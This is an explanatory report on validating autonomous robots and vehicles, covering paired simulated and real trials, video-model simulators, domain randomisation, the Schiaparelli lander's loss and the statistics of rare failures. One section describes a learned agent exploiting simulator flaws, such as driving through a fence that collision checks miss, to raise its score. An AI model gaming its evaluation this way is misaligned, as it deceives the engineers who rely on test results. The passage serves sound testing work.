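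Human behaviour is harder to model than mechanical wear. Simulators typically give people fixed walking patterns and a few basic reactions, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a robot may learn to exploit this. For example, a vehicle trained among simulated pedestrians who always step aside may learn not to slow down. DSIAC, a US Department of Defense information centre, says that it is often impossible to model precisely how an adversary will act. An adversary can also adapt to the robot, for example by putting cardboard boxes in the ground vehicle's way if it stops for every obstacle. The difference between simulated and real human behaviour is also hard to measure, because a person who has already met the robot may behave differently the next time.

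### Measuring the gap with paired trials

In a paired trial, engineers run one test situation both physically and in simulation. For the ground vehicle, they might survey a slope, measure the water in its soil, record the vehicle's exact starting position, and build the same slope in the simulator. They then run the same software on both slopes and score both runs by the same rule. They need many pairs because chance affects every run and because the simulator may be accurate on some slopes but not on others.

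Each simulated trial has to match its physical counterpart, and ordinary faults can prevent this. Li and colleagues describe a simulated evaluation in which a scheduling fault started four runs from states 20, 5, 22 and 7 instead of 4, 5, 6 and 7. Physical conditions also drift. In another example, a robot that had succeeded in 13 of 20 trials failed all 8 repeat trials from the same starting conditions after someone had reorganised the laboratory. If the simulated trials had matched the old laboratory, comparing them with the new physical results would have made the effect of the reorganisation look like a simulator error.

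Scoring is another source of error. *Physical AI* gives the example of a simulator that counts a part as inserted once it reaches the right depth, even though it would not hold in a real fixture. The success rate could then be too high even if the simulated movement were perfect.

Engineers can also feed the actions recorded in a physical run into the simulator and measure how far the two paths diverge. If **s** is the robot's state and *T* the number of time steps, the *offline replay error* is

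(1/*T*) Σ ‖**s**ₜ(simulation) − **s**ₜ(reality)‖²

This needs no new field trial, but because it is open-loop, it misses errors that matter only in a closed loop.

*Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) presents a program that uses flight logs to recreate a drone's real behaviour in simulation, then alters the recreated situation to look for dangerous variants. This keeps the tests close to a real flight. However, as with any tuned simulator, a close match to the flight used for tuning is weak evidence of accuracy.

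### Predicting rates, rankings and failures

Suppose engineers test four versions of the ground vehicle's software, A to D, in many paired crossings. All the figures are invented.

| Software | Real success rate | Simulated success rate | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 71% | −21 |
| B | 85% | 60% | −25 |
| C | 74% | 43% | −31 |
| D | 60% | 20% | −40 |

The simulator ranks the four versions correctly, so it would help the engineers choose A. But it understates every success rate, by 29 points on average. If the owners require 80%, all four versions would fail in simulation, including the two that actually meet the requirement.

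Researchers choose a statistic according to the question. The mean bias error, which *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) uses for a simulated surgical robot, is the average of the simulated rates minus the real ones, here −29 points. Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the rates and is 1 in this example. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points fit a straight line, and here it exceeds 0.99. Both correlations can be high even when the simulated rates are far too low, as they are here.

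The *mean maximum rank violation* measures how large the simulator's ranking mistakes are. An agent's violation is the largest real difference in performance between it and any agent that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, and the metric is the average violation across all agents. If the simulator had swapped A and B, whose real scores differ by 7 points, the violation would be 7 points for each of them and zero for C and D, for an average of 3.5 points.

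A simulator can match a robot's real success rate and still predict failures in the wrong places. If the real vehicle fails on 4 of 20 slopes and the simulated one fails on 4 others, both success rates are 80%, but the correlation between the paired outcomes is −0.25. Engineers who used this simulator to decide where the vehicle may drive would close four safe slopes and leave four dangerous ones open.

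Real experiments show a milder version of this. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), a paper on statistically correcting simulated results, reports three sets of 60 paired trials with two learned robot control programs, Diffusion Policy and π₀.

| Program and setting | Real average score | Simulated average score | Correlation between paired outcomes |
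|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 0.246 | 0.188 | 0.70 |
| π₀, moderate correlation | 0.825 | 0.820 | 0.59 |
| π₀, low correlation | 0.983 | 0.932 | −0.05 |

The closest match between simulated and real averages was 0.825 against 0.820, but the correlation was only 0.59, so the simulator predicted the overall score far better than the individual outcomes. In the setting where the correlation was −0.05, the real robot almost never failed, which left very little variation for the simulator to predict.

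The field evidence on individual faults is mixed. The workshop report *Software Engineering for Robotics* (2024) says that faults found in simulation are unlikely to occur in the field. In tests of the weeding robot Oz, however, simulation reproduced three of the five faults seen outdoors.

### Three simulators compared with one real robot arm

Much of the recent evidence from paired simulated and real trials concerns robot arms, because a tabletop scene is easier to reset than outdoor terrain. Kadian and colleagues had earlier proposed measuring a simulator's usefulness by the Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores. In 2024 the SIMPLER project applied similar comparisons to robot arms and found that mismatches in images and motor control were major obstacles.

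*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares SIMPLER with two other simulators, REALM and VLA-Arena. The researchers tested five learned control programs, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, on nine tabletop tasks. They changed the lighting and image quality, the positions of objects, the wording of the instruction, or the objects themselves. For each combination of program, task and type of change, they ran 20 simulated trials and 5 real ones. The study included 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials.

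REALM ranked the programs most accurately, with an average rank correlation of 0.70 across the four types of change, compared with 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER. The correlations varied widely between types of change. VLA-Arena ranked the programs perfectly when the researchers changed the wording, but its rank correlation was zero when they changed the images.

The researchers also measured which changes did the most damage. For each program, they scored the least damaging change 0 and the most damaging 1, then averaged the scores across programs.

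| | Images | Positions | Wording | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | Not included |

A developer relying on VLA-Arena would work on object positions, although unfamiliar objects caused more trouble on the real robot. REALM ranked these problems in the right order. The researchers conclude that simulators which rank programs well also make them fail in realistic ways, but with only three simulators, the evidence is at most suggestive.

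The rankings are also less certain than they appear. With five programs, swapping two adjacent programs in the ranking lowers a perfect rank correlation to 0.9. Each program had about 45 real trials for each type of change, so its measured real success rate has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, and some of the real rankings could be wrong.

Training the programs briefly on data from REALM raised its average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. A program that has never seen simulated images may fail simply because they look unfamiliar, which is probably why the training helped. The researchers warn that too much of this training can leave a program repeating fixed movements, which hides how well it copes with anything new.

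Careful modelling can also reduce errors in the success rates themselves. Li and colleagues describe a study of one two-armed robot in which the average score error was 17.54 points with a standard open-source method and 6.97 with a detailed reconstruction of the robot's workplace. That result covers ten combinations of task and control program in a single workplace.

### Video models as simulators

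Since about 2025, researchers have also used video-generating AI models as robot simulators. The model takes the current camera images and the robot's planned movements and predicts the next images. The robot's software uses the predicted images to choose its next movements, and the cycle repeats. Researchers don't have to build a digital copy of every object or write equations for how cloth folds, but the simulated physics is limited to what the model has learned from its training videos.

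*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) compares a video simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The team built the simulator by further training Veo 2, a general video model, on recordings of robots at work. They tested eight versions of the control software for a two-armed robot, using five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The simulator ranked the versions accurately in familiar scenes, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

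The team also edited the starting images to add coloured cloths, soft toys or unfamiliar objects, and recreated the edited scenes physically. For the best version of the software, the predicted and real success rates in these scenes had a correlation of 0.86. The simulator correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would cause the most trouble. It also showed the robot touching a person's hand while reaching for a block, and closing a laptop with scissors on the keyboard. Both happened again when the team recreated the situations with real props.

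The video model simulated contact between objects poorly, especially when they were small, and in one run an object appeared from nowhere. Each run lasted only 8 seconds, and the ground vehicle's two-hour crossing was 900 times as long. For driving, some developers use video models only to generate sensor input, which is what the models do best, and use a conventional simulator for traffic and physics. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes one such system, OmniDreams.

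Some later papers report even closer agreement between simulators and real robots. *RoboWorld* (2026) ran eight control programs in a video simulator and compared the results with a leaderboard of real trials. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.989. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested six programs in 90 matched sessions each and got a correlation of 0.983. This test was easier because the simulator received the sequence of actions for each session, so the programs never had to respond to its mistakes.

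These high correlations don't guarantee accurate success rates. *PrimeSim* (2026) includes a test in which one video model achieved a correlation of 0.91 while understating the success rates of the three best programs by 12 to 18 points. In *DreamTrue* (2026), ordinary video models erred in the other direction for weak programs, because they sometimes showed a task being completed after the robot had failed to grasp the object. The fitted line was

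predicted rate = 0.919 × reference rate + 0.087

so a program with a success rate of 10% would appear to have about 18%, while one with 90% would appear to have about 91%. Both studies used a conventional simulator as the reference, which leaves open how large the errors would be against a real robot.

Simulations can also rank control programs in the wrong order. *Compression Forcing* (2026) reports that one video model ranked an early version of a control program above the finished version, although the finished version did better in reality. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models misranked two programs when the researchers generated each prediction in only two steps to save computing time.

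A video simulator also lacks an exact record of where each object is, so a person or another AI model has to watch the video and judge whether the attempt succeeded. AI judges make many mistakes. Li and colleagues report that the best of 13 on one benchmark had a balanced accuracy of only 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. On another benchmark, a judge labelled 61 of 101 failed attempts as successful.

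### Domain randomisation and its limits

If engineers don't know the exact grip of wet clay, they can train the vehicle on many different values. *Domain randomisation* means varying a simulator's parameters during training or testing. Besides grip, engineers might vary the lighting, the vehicle's weight, the sensor noise and the delay before the motors respond. Software that works across the whole range is more likely to work at the real value. Aljalbout and colleagues say the method played a large part in some of the field's best results, including drones that race at champion level.

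Varying a simulation's parameters between test trials shows which ones the robot is sensitive to, but the success rate depends on the ranges the engineers chose. Suppose a ground vehicle climbs a slope whenever the grip coefficient exceeds 0.4. If the engineers spread the coefficient evenly between 0.3 and 0.6, the vehicle succeeds in 67% of simulated trials. If the values on the real hillside are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.45, it succeeds in only 33% of trials there.

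A greater limitation is that engineers can vary only what the simulator has a parameter for. In the *RoverDevKit* comparison, the model calculated a sinkage of about 24 mm almost regardless of soil stiffness. Testing thousands of random stiffness values would therefore have produced similar results, which might have looked reassuring even though all were well above the 1–14 mm measured on the rig. Similarly, varying the number of falling snowflakes would not show what happens when snow settles on parked cars.

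Many simulators add independent random errors to each sensor reading, but Aljalbout and colleagues note that real errors often persist from one reading to the next. For example, a splash of mud on the camera can hide the same part of the view for ten minutes. Software can average out independent errors over a few frames, but not an obstruction that lasts this long.

### How a learned agent exploits simulator errors

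An agent that learns by trial and error in simulation keeps whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. If the ground vehicle's simulator checks for collisions every 10 milliseconds, a vehicle travelling at 3 m/s moves 3 cm between checks, so a thin fence wire could pass through its bumper undetected. During millions of practice runs, the software may happen to drive through a fence at the right speed and save several minutes. That raises its score, so training reinforces the behaviour.

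If engineers test the vehicle in the simulator it was trained in, it will drive through the fence again and pass, because the test contains the same error as the training. In the notation used for regression tests, training has raised the simulated success rate *s* partly by increasing the bias *b*, so the real vehicle may not have improved.

This also limits the value of earlier paired trials. A simulator may match the real robot's behaviour with older software that kept away from fences, then give badly wrong results for new software that has learned to drive through them. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* gives the same warning about video simulators, which may misrank a controller that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the model. After substantial retraining, engineers need to run new paired trials.

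The simulated score of the best candidate can be too high simply because it was selected, even when no candidate exploits a bug. Li and colleagues cite a calculation in which someone tests 27 candidates in 100 simulated runs each and picks the highest score. That score is on average 9.8 points too high, because it usually reflects luck as well as ability. Retesting the chosen candidate in new random runs of the same simulator would correct for the luck but not for the simulator's errors.

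Changing the test conditions can expose some weaknesses. In another study that Li and colleagues describe, AI agents designed training methods for robot software and could check their progress on a development test. When the final test included unseen disturbances, scores were 19 points lower than in development on one benchmark and 41 points lower on another. The development and final tests both took place in simulation, so the drop shows how far software can adapt to a familiar test even before it is tried in the field.

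Engineers can also train the vehicle in one simulator and test it in another that handles collisions differently. If it drives through fences in the first simulator and hits them in the second, the engineers have found the problem without damaging a vehicle. But two simulators can share an error, particularly if their developers relied on the same soil model. A few climbs on real clay would test the ground vehicle's wheels better than a second simulator with the same equations.

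## Why uncertainty about both the environment and the agent calls for physical trials

Engineers can plan a few climbs on real clay when they suspect that their simulator gets clay wrong and know how much the vehicle depends on grip. Often they know less, and may not know what the ground ahead is like or which of its features the vehicle's software responds to. If they know neither, they can't tell which parts of the simulator need to be accurate, and they can't find out by running more simulations.

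Parts of this argument appear in defence guidance. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems says that learned components may have no underlying physical model that consistently predicts their outputs, so testers must test the whole system thoroughly. DSIAC makes a similar point about the environment, noting that a warehouse robot or a vehicle confined to a controlled area faces far fewer unknowns than a military system, and that a drone receives very different sensor data when it moves from a dense city to a coast. The four cases below are a reconstruction that joins these points into one argument, and their figures are invented.

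### Four cases

Here "well known" means known well enough to support the claim that engineers want to make.

| | Environment well known | Environment poorly known |
|---|---|---|
| Agent well known | Simulation can estimate the success rate | Simulation can show which conditions cause failure, but not how common they are |
| Agent poorly known | Simulation can show how the agent behaves in a copy of the environment | Simulation can find faults, but nobody can say which features it must get right |

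Suppose the robot in the measured warehouse described earlier is a cart that stops whenever its laser scanner measures anything closer than 2 m. Engineers know which scans the building can produce and how the cart will respond to each, so a simulation can predict the cart's behaviour well. They need only a few physical runs, to check the measurements.

If engineers put the same stopping rule in the ground vehicle and send it into unmapped country, they still know the agent but no longer know the environment. The rule tells them what to look for. Tall grass, fog and slippery soil matter because they change the scanner's measurements or the braking distance, while the colour of the cattle doesn't. Suppose the vehicle completes 98% of simulated crossings in short grass and 20% in tall grass. Its overall success rate is

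P(success) = Σ P(success | condition) × P(condition)

The simulation estimates the success rate in each condition, and surveyors can measure how common each condition is in the countryside without taking the vehicle. If a quarter of the routes have tall grass, and the vehicle succeeds on 20% of those and 98% of the rest, the overall rate is 0.75 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.20, or 78.5%. If nobody knows how fog affects the scanner, engineers can test one on a tripod in fog.

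In the opposite case, a supplier delivers a warehouse cart with learned camera software that nobody can explain. Engineers can photograph and measure the whole building, copy it in the simulator and run the software there without a theory of how it makes decisions. With 500 possible positions, four loads and two lighting settings, there are 4,000 starting situations, few enough to try each one many times. But the copy must include everything the software responds to, and a camera may pick up reflections from the floor that the laser scanner would have missed. How well the engineers know the warehouse therefore depends partly on the agent.

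The hardest case is learned camera software in unmapped terrain. To decide what the simulator must get right, engineers need to know which features affect the software, but they can't discover that by testing unless they know what the terrain contains. Running the software in a thousand simulated valleys will probably still reveal faults. But engineers can't infer a low real failure rate from a low simulated one, because they have no grounds for saying that the simulator's errors are in features the software ignores. A physical trial puts the real vehicle on real ground without anyone having to list the important features first.

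### Why having the code is not enough

Engineers may be uncertain about how an agent will behave because its supplier keeps the code secret, but they can be uncertain even when they have all the code. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that developers train a machine-learning model by showing it many examples and correcting its wrong outputs, rather than by writing the rules for reaching an answer. The training process adjusts the model's parameters. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, which generally have no straightforward interpretation. An engineer could inspect every one and still not know whether a shadow on wet clay will make the vehicle brake.

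The guidebook adds that such models can be sensitive to small changes in their input, which, along with their opacity, makes it harder to generalise from particular tests. It treats AI that follows human-written rules as ordinary software, for which standard test methods are adequate. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems, however, says that large, complex software can be nearly impossible to analyse fully even if it involves no learning. Many separate programs interact in a robot, so it seems safer to assume that learning isn't the only source of uncertainty about the agent.

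Some software also continues to learn after deployment, although according to the guidebook this is not yet widespread. In one of its examples, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change may be barely noticeable until the vehicle comes to a brown field. Test results for such a vehicle describe only how it behaved at the time of the test, because its later behaviour depends partly on where it has been.

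Engineers can reduce their uncertainty about an agent by recording its internal data during tests. These records help them distinguish a coding error from poor training data or a faulty sensor, but according to the guidebook, the records may not be enough to make an AI component understandable. Engineers can also add a simpler program that monitors the vehicle and takes over if something goes wrong, a method called *runtime assurance*. They can predict what this monitor will do even when they can't predict what the learned software will do. But the monitor also relies on sensors and on its designers' assumptions about what might go wrong.

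### Sixty-six pairs and 220 triples

The engineers listed twelve environmental features for the ground vehicle, such as rain and slope. They can test each one separately, but some failures occur only when two or three features are present together. For example, the vehicle might handle wet soil and steep slopes separately but slide on a steep slope of wet soil. The number of possible pairs is (12 × 11) / 2 = 66, and the number of possible triples is (12 × 11 × 10) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 220.

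Knowing the agent can greatly shorten this list. If engineers know that only slope, soil moisture and vegetation height affect the vehicle's success, only three pairs and one triple remain, and they can compare the simulator with physical measurements for all four. If they don't know which features matter, all 286 combinations remain candidates.

Simulating the combinations is easy, since every simulated crossing has a value for all twelve features and so includes all 66 pairs and 220 triples. It is harder to know whether the simulator gets their joint effects right. For example, rain makes soil slippery and a low sun dazzles the camera, but together they also produce glare from puddles. A simulator that calculates the effects of rain and sun separately will leave out the glare, however many crossings it runs. If a team took one week to check each combination against physical data, checking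 all 286 would take five and a half years.

Most of the combinations are probably harmless, and experienced engineers could rule out many of them without testing. The count shows how much they would have to check or assume, but it doesn't measure how likely the vehicle is to fail. It also covers only the listed features, and adding a thirteenth, such as mud on the camera lens, would create another 12 pairs and 66 triples.

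### A loss that appears only when both are real

Interactions can also occur between the environment and the agent. Suppose the engineers' first simulation has smooth ground and a vehicle whose tilt sensor responds instantly, and the vehicle completes 98% of its crossings. When they make the ground realistically rough but leave the sensor unchanged, the success rate falls to 96%. When they instead keep the ground smooth and give the sensor a realistic delay of 0.2 seconds, the rate is 97%.

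| | Sensor without delay | Sensor with delay |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth ground | 98% | 97% |
| Rough ground | 96% | Predicted 95%, field result 80% |

The rough ground costs 2 points and the delay costs 1, so the engineers add the losses and predict 95% for the real vehicle. (Multiplying the two relative losses, 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) × (0.97/0.98), also gives about 95%.) In the field, the vehicle completes only 80% of its crossings. The interaction is the part of the result that the separate losses don't explain:

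80 − 96 − 97 + 98 = −15 percentage points

The vehicle uses its tilt to work out the height of the ground ahead. On smooth ground its tilt hardly changes, so a reading that is 0.2 seconds old is nearly correct. On rough ground, a bump may tilt the vehicle at 15° per second, so the delayed reading is wrong by 3°. At a distance of 10 m, a 3° error shifts the apparent height of the ground by about half a metre. The software then mistakes some ditches for level ground, and the vehicle drives into them. If the sensor responded instantly, the bumps would do little harm.

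Once engineers know about this mechanism, they can simulate rough ground and the delay together and should get a result close to 80%. Before the field trial they had little reason to try, because each change alone seemed almost harmless. Even if they had simulated both as a precaution, the result would have been right only if the simulated bumps were sharp enough and the delay long enough. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems warns that tests with simplified equipment may miss interactions in the complete system.

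The field result alone doesn't prove an interaction, even if there were enough crossings to rule out chance. The 15-point shortfall could come from something absent from every simulation, such as wire fences that would stop the vehicle whatever its sensor. To find out, engineers could fit a much faster tilt sensor and repeat the crossings. If the success rate rose to about 96%, the delay would be the likely cause. If it stayed near 80%, they would have to look for another cause.

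### The loss of the Schiaparelli lander

In 2016 the European Space Agency (ESA) sent a lander called Schiaparelli to Mars to test landing technology for a later mission. The lander had to control its own descent, and it hit the ground at about 150 m/s. *ExoMars 2016*, the report of the official inquiry chaired by Tolker-Nielsen (2017), explains how two errors combined to cause the crash.

*The ExoMars Schiaparelli Entry, Descent and Landing Demonstrator Module (EDM) System Design* (Ball, Blancquaert and colleagues, 2022) describes final tests of the lander's parachute at a NASA facility and a field campaign for its radar. But the only tool for checking the performance of the whole landing sequence was a simulation. It combined models of the atmosphere, parachute, sensors and thrusters with the guidance algorithms, and engineers ran it repeatedly with randomly varied parameters. They also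 had a hardware-in-the-loop bench with a real rotation sensor, but they had no way to feed simulated motion into that sensor, so they used it only to check electrical connections and whether its signals had the correct sign.

The simulated parachute opened too gently. At about twice the speed of sound, a real parachute's open area changes rapidly and the canopy can swing from side to side, but the model included neither effect. The other error concerned the rotation sensor, which could not measure turns above a certain speed. When the lander exceeded that limit, the sensor raised a warning called a saturation flag. The engineers believed the flag lasted 15 milliseconds, but it lasted much longer, and nobody had tested its duration after the sensor was delivered.

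During the descent, the two errors led to the crash in this way:

1. The parachute opened and the lander began to swing about 2.5 times a second. It soon turned faster than the sensor could measure.
2. While the flag was raised, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the sensor's maximum rate. The lander was really swinging back and forth. The software's estimate of its orientation became wrong by about 165°, which is almost upside down.
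3. The swinging died away, and the lander descended normally under its parachute. The wrong estimate remained.
4. The radar switched on and measured the distance to the ground correctly. To get the altitude, the software multiplied this distance by the cosine of the lander's estimated angle from the vertical. The cosine of 165° is about −0.97, so a distance of 4 km would give an altitude of −3.9 km.
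5. The software detected that the radar and its own estimates disagreed. After 5 seconds it accepted the radar data anyway, because the lander couldn't land without it, but it continued to use the wrong orientation.
6. The negative altitude made the software release the parachute and then switch off the thrusters after only 3 seconds. The lander was still about 3.7 km up, and it fell for 34 seconds.

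The length of the flag mattered because the software calculated orientation by adding up rotation over time:

θ(*t*) = θ(0) + ∫ ω d*t*

Here θ is the angle and ω is the rate of rotation. If the sensor's limit were 180° per second (an invented figure), a flag lasting 15 milliseconds would add a turn of only 2.7°. To add 165°, it would have to last about 0.9 seconds.

Tolker-Nielsen reports that the landing would probably have succeeded with a 15-millisecond flag. If the parachute had moved as gently as in the simulation, the sensor would not have reached its limit, and the length of the flag would not have mattered.

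| | Flag lasts 15 ms, as assumed | Flag lasts much longer, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle parachute motion, as simulated | Sensor stays within its limit | Sensor stays within its limit |
| Violent parachute motion, as on Mars | Small error, landing probably succeeds | Large error, lander crashes |

The pattern is the same as in the ground vehicle's crossings, but agent and environment are harder to separate here because the parachute was part of the lander's body, and the modelling error concerned how that body would move in Martian air. The software involved no machine learning, and specialists found that it had performed as expected. It even reproduced an error in its specification about the direction of rotation, though this did not affect the crash. Software that passed verification could therefore still contribute to a failure of validation.

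Engineers might have prevented the crash without a full test landing. One preflight simulation had shown a rotation rate above 150° per second, but nobody followed it up with a worst-case analysis. After the crash, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory simulated the parachute opening with a more detailed model, and in many runs the rotation rate exceeded the sensor's limit. A physical test of the sensor beyond that limit would probably have shown how long the flag lasted. The inquiry recommended a simple software check that could have rejected a negative altitude.

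Each of these measures depended on someone suspecting a problem, and the simulation had made one seem unlikely. Its inaccurate parachute model predicted rotation rates below the sensor's limit, so engineers did not treat saturation as a danger when they designed the guidance system. The error in the model had therefore helped to hide the fault in how the system handled the sensor.

### Running the real software in the simulator

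One objection is that engineers don't need to understand the software, because they can run the real program in the simulator and see what it does. This works in the warehouse, even though the software may be opaque, because the engineers can give it nearly the same inputs as the real building would.

In unmapped country they can't be sure of doing that. Write *f* for the software, *o* for the real sensor data and *o*′ for the simulated data. The field trial shows *f*(*o*) and the simulation shows *f*(*o*′). Even if the two programs are identical, the results can differ because the inputs do. For some software, engineers can limit the difference:

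| *f*(*o*) − *f*(*o*′) | ≤ *L* × | *o* − *o*′ |

*L* is the most that the output can change for each unit of change in the input. Suppose a hand-written rule sets the vehicle's speed at 0.2 m/s for every metre of clear ground ahead. *L* is then 0.2 per second, and a simulated distance that is wrong by 5 cm changes the speed by at most 1 cm/s. For learned camera software, engineers may not know *L*, or it may be too large for the formula to be useful. The Department of Defense's warning about sensitivity to small changes in input applies to such software.

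Testing a robot's real software also requires realistic sensors and a realistic body. Schiaparelli's simulator contained all the guidance algorithms, but its other models never produced the prolonged sensor saturation that occurred on Mars. A real sensor on a test bench helps only if engineers can make it respond as it would in use, and they couldn't do that on Schiaparelli's bench.

The objection therefore holds when engineers can reproduce the environment, and it is a good reason to test the real software rather than a simplified version. When the environment is poorly known, engineers who run the real software still cannot be sure that its inputs are right.

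### Randomising the simulated world

Engineers could also try to cover the unknown with domain randomisation. This is a stronger objection because they don't need to know the real conditions exactly. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems says that automatic randomisation can produce scenarios which traditional testing might overlook, and it describes simulation in general as "a solution to address all operational conditions and edge cases". But it also warns that a simulator's assumptions may not fully represent the complexity of the real world, and that relying too much on simulation may lead to unexpected performance problems in use.

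The Schiaparelli case supports the warning. Its engineers varied the parameters in their simulation, but the parachute model had no parameter for rapid changes in the canopy's area. The inquiry found that these changes alone could explain the unexpectedly fast rotation. Tolker-Nielsen writes that the results of such an analysis "become meaningless" if one model is not sufficiently representative.

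One of the runs before the flight did produce a worrying rotation rate, so that judgement is a little too harsh on randomisation. A different kind of randomisation might have worked better. For the later mission, the inquiry recommended simulating a simple oscillating force in the parachute line and varying its strength and direction. Because this varies the effect on the lander directly, engineers don't need to know exactly how the air moves the parachute, and the test can cover causes that nobody has modelled.

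Engineers could push the simulated ground vehicle at random, blank out parts of its camera image or delay its messages. A push might represent a hidden root, a gust of wind or a collision with a sheep. If the vehicle fails after a gentle push, the engineers have found a weakness worth investigating, whatever might cause such a push in reality.

This works best when a few numbers can describe the effect. A push has a direction, a strength and a duration, but a camera image with a million pixels takes at least a million numbers to describe. Random changes to the pixels would mostly produce images that no camera would record, and would miss the pattern of wet leaves that confuses the software.

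The Department of Defense also recommends searching simulations for conditions where a system's behaviour changes abruptly, and using the results to choose physical tests. For example, if the simulated vehicle starts to slide at 12°, engineers might concentrate their field trials on slopes between 10° and 14°. According to the guidebook, this method needs sufficiently representative models. If the vehicle starts to slide on real clay at 6°, those trials may all fail without revealing that angle, so it would be sensible to include some ordinary slopes that the simulator did not select.

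Randomisation therefore makes simulation much better at finding weaknesses, and it can cover some unknown causes, but it can't show that the remaining ones are harmless.

### Field trials sample only a few places

The third objection is that field trials, like simulation, cover only a small part of what the vehicle will meet. The objection is clearly right about coverage. Suppose each of the twelve features has six settings and keeps one setting throughout a crossing. Each pair of features then has 36 possible combinations, for a total of 2,376 across all 66 pairs. A single crossing covers 66 of them, or just under 3%. Ten crossings could cover at most 660, or 28%, and ten crossings of one valley in the same week would probably cover far fewer. For triples, ten crossings could cover at most 2,200 of the 47,520 combinations, or less than 5%. A thousand simulated crossings could cover far more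 of the combinations for both pairs and triples.

But field trials include the real combined effects of these features, such as glare from puddles, whether or not anyone thought to model them. Schiaparelli's flight also showed investigators something that engineers had not predicted. Its spin changed during the descent, perhaps because its thermal blankets came apart unevenly, though this had no apparent link to the crash.

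Engineers can also use field trials to estimate a vehicle's success rate in use without having to understand either the agent or the environment. If they choose routes and dates at random from all those on which the vehicle will work, the success rate in the trials is an estimate of that rate, although a rough one if there are only a few trials.

Real field trials rarely meet this standard. Testers tend to choose places they can reach and have permission to drive in, and they can't randomly sample next year's weather or an enemy's future tactics. The vehicle may also change. The Department of Defense says that AI-enabled systems normally go through rapid configuration changes, so trials of last month's software may be weaker evidence about this month's.

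A field trial can miss a critical problem if its conditions differ from those of the mission. Schiaparelli's programme planned but cancelled a subsonic high-altitude drop test. Tolker-Nielsen concludes that this test would not have revealed the error in the parachute model. The troublesome forces grow rapidly above 1.4 times the speed of sound, and the parachute opened on Mars at about twice the speed of sound.

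The third objection therefore shows that field trials are not sufficient, but not that simulation can replace them. Even a successful trial in the right conditions can leave a serious fault undiscovered. Schiaparelli's flight was a trial of the technology for ESA's next Mars lander, whose parachute model was based on Schiaparelli's. If the saturation flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds, Schiaparelli would probably have landed safely, and the inquiry thought the error in the parachute model would probably never have been found.

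## What field trials and simulation can each show about rare failures

One safe landing on Mars would have been weak evidence that Schiaparelli's design was sound. A long run of successes is stronger evidence, and engineers can calculate how strong it is.

Suppose the ground vehicle fails with probability *p* on every crossing, and no crossing affects another. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 1%, the vehicle would complete 299 crossings in a row with a probability of 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. Engineers who see 299 successes and no failures can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that *p* is below 1%. The number of successes they need for any other bound is

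*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3/*p*.

With one field crossing a day at $30,000 each, the costs are:

| Crossings without a failure | Bound on *p* | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10 days | $300,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 10 months | $9 million |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 8 years | $90 million |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 82 years | $900 million |

A single failure raises the price. To claim that *p* is below 1% after one failure, engineers need 473 crossings instead of 299.

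Whether a bound of 1% is good enough depends on the kind of failure. Owners may accept a vehicle that gets stuck once in 100 crossings, but not one that hits a person that often. If they want fewer than one such accident in 10,000 crossings, they can't confirm that rate through field trials with one vehicle.

### Miles needed to match human drivers

Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the US research organisation RAND, calculates that a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

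This is a minimum, because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also considered cars whose true death rate was 20% lower than that of human drivers. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the same fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so testers need fewer miles to measure them. The failure-free distance falls to 3.9 million miles for reported injuries, and the distance needed to detect a 20% improvement falls to 161 million. A larger improvement would take fewer miles to detect.

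### What 271 million driverless miles can establish

Waymo, the largest operator of driverless cars in the United States, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with those of average human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
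| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row implies about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. A 95% confidence interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so even at the upper end, the reduction would be 85%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

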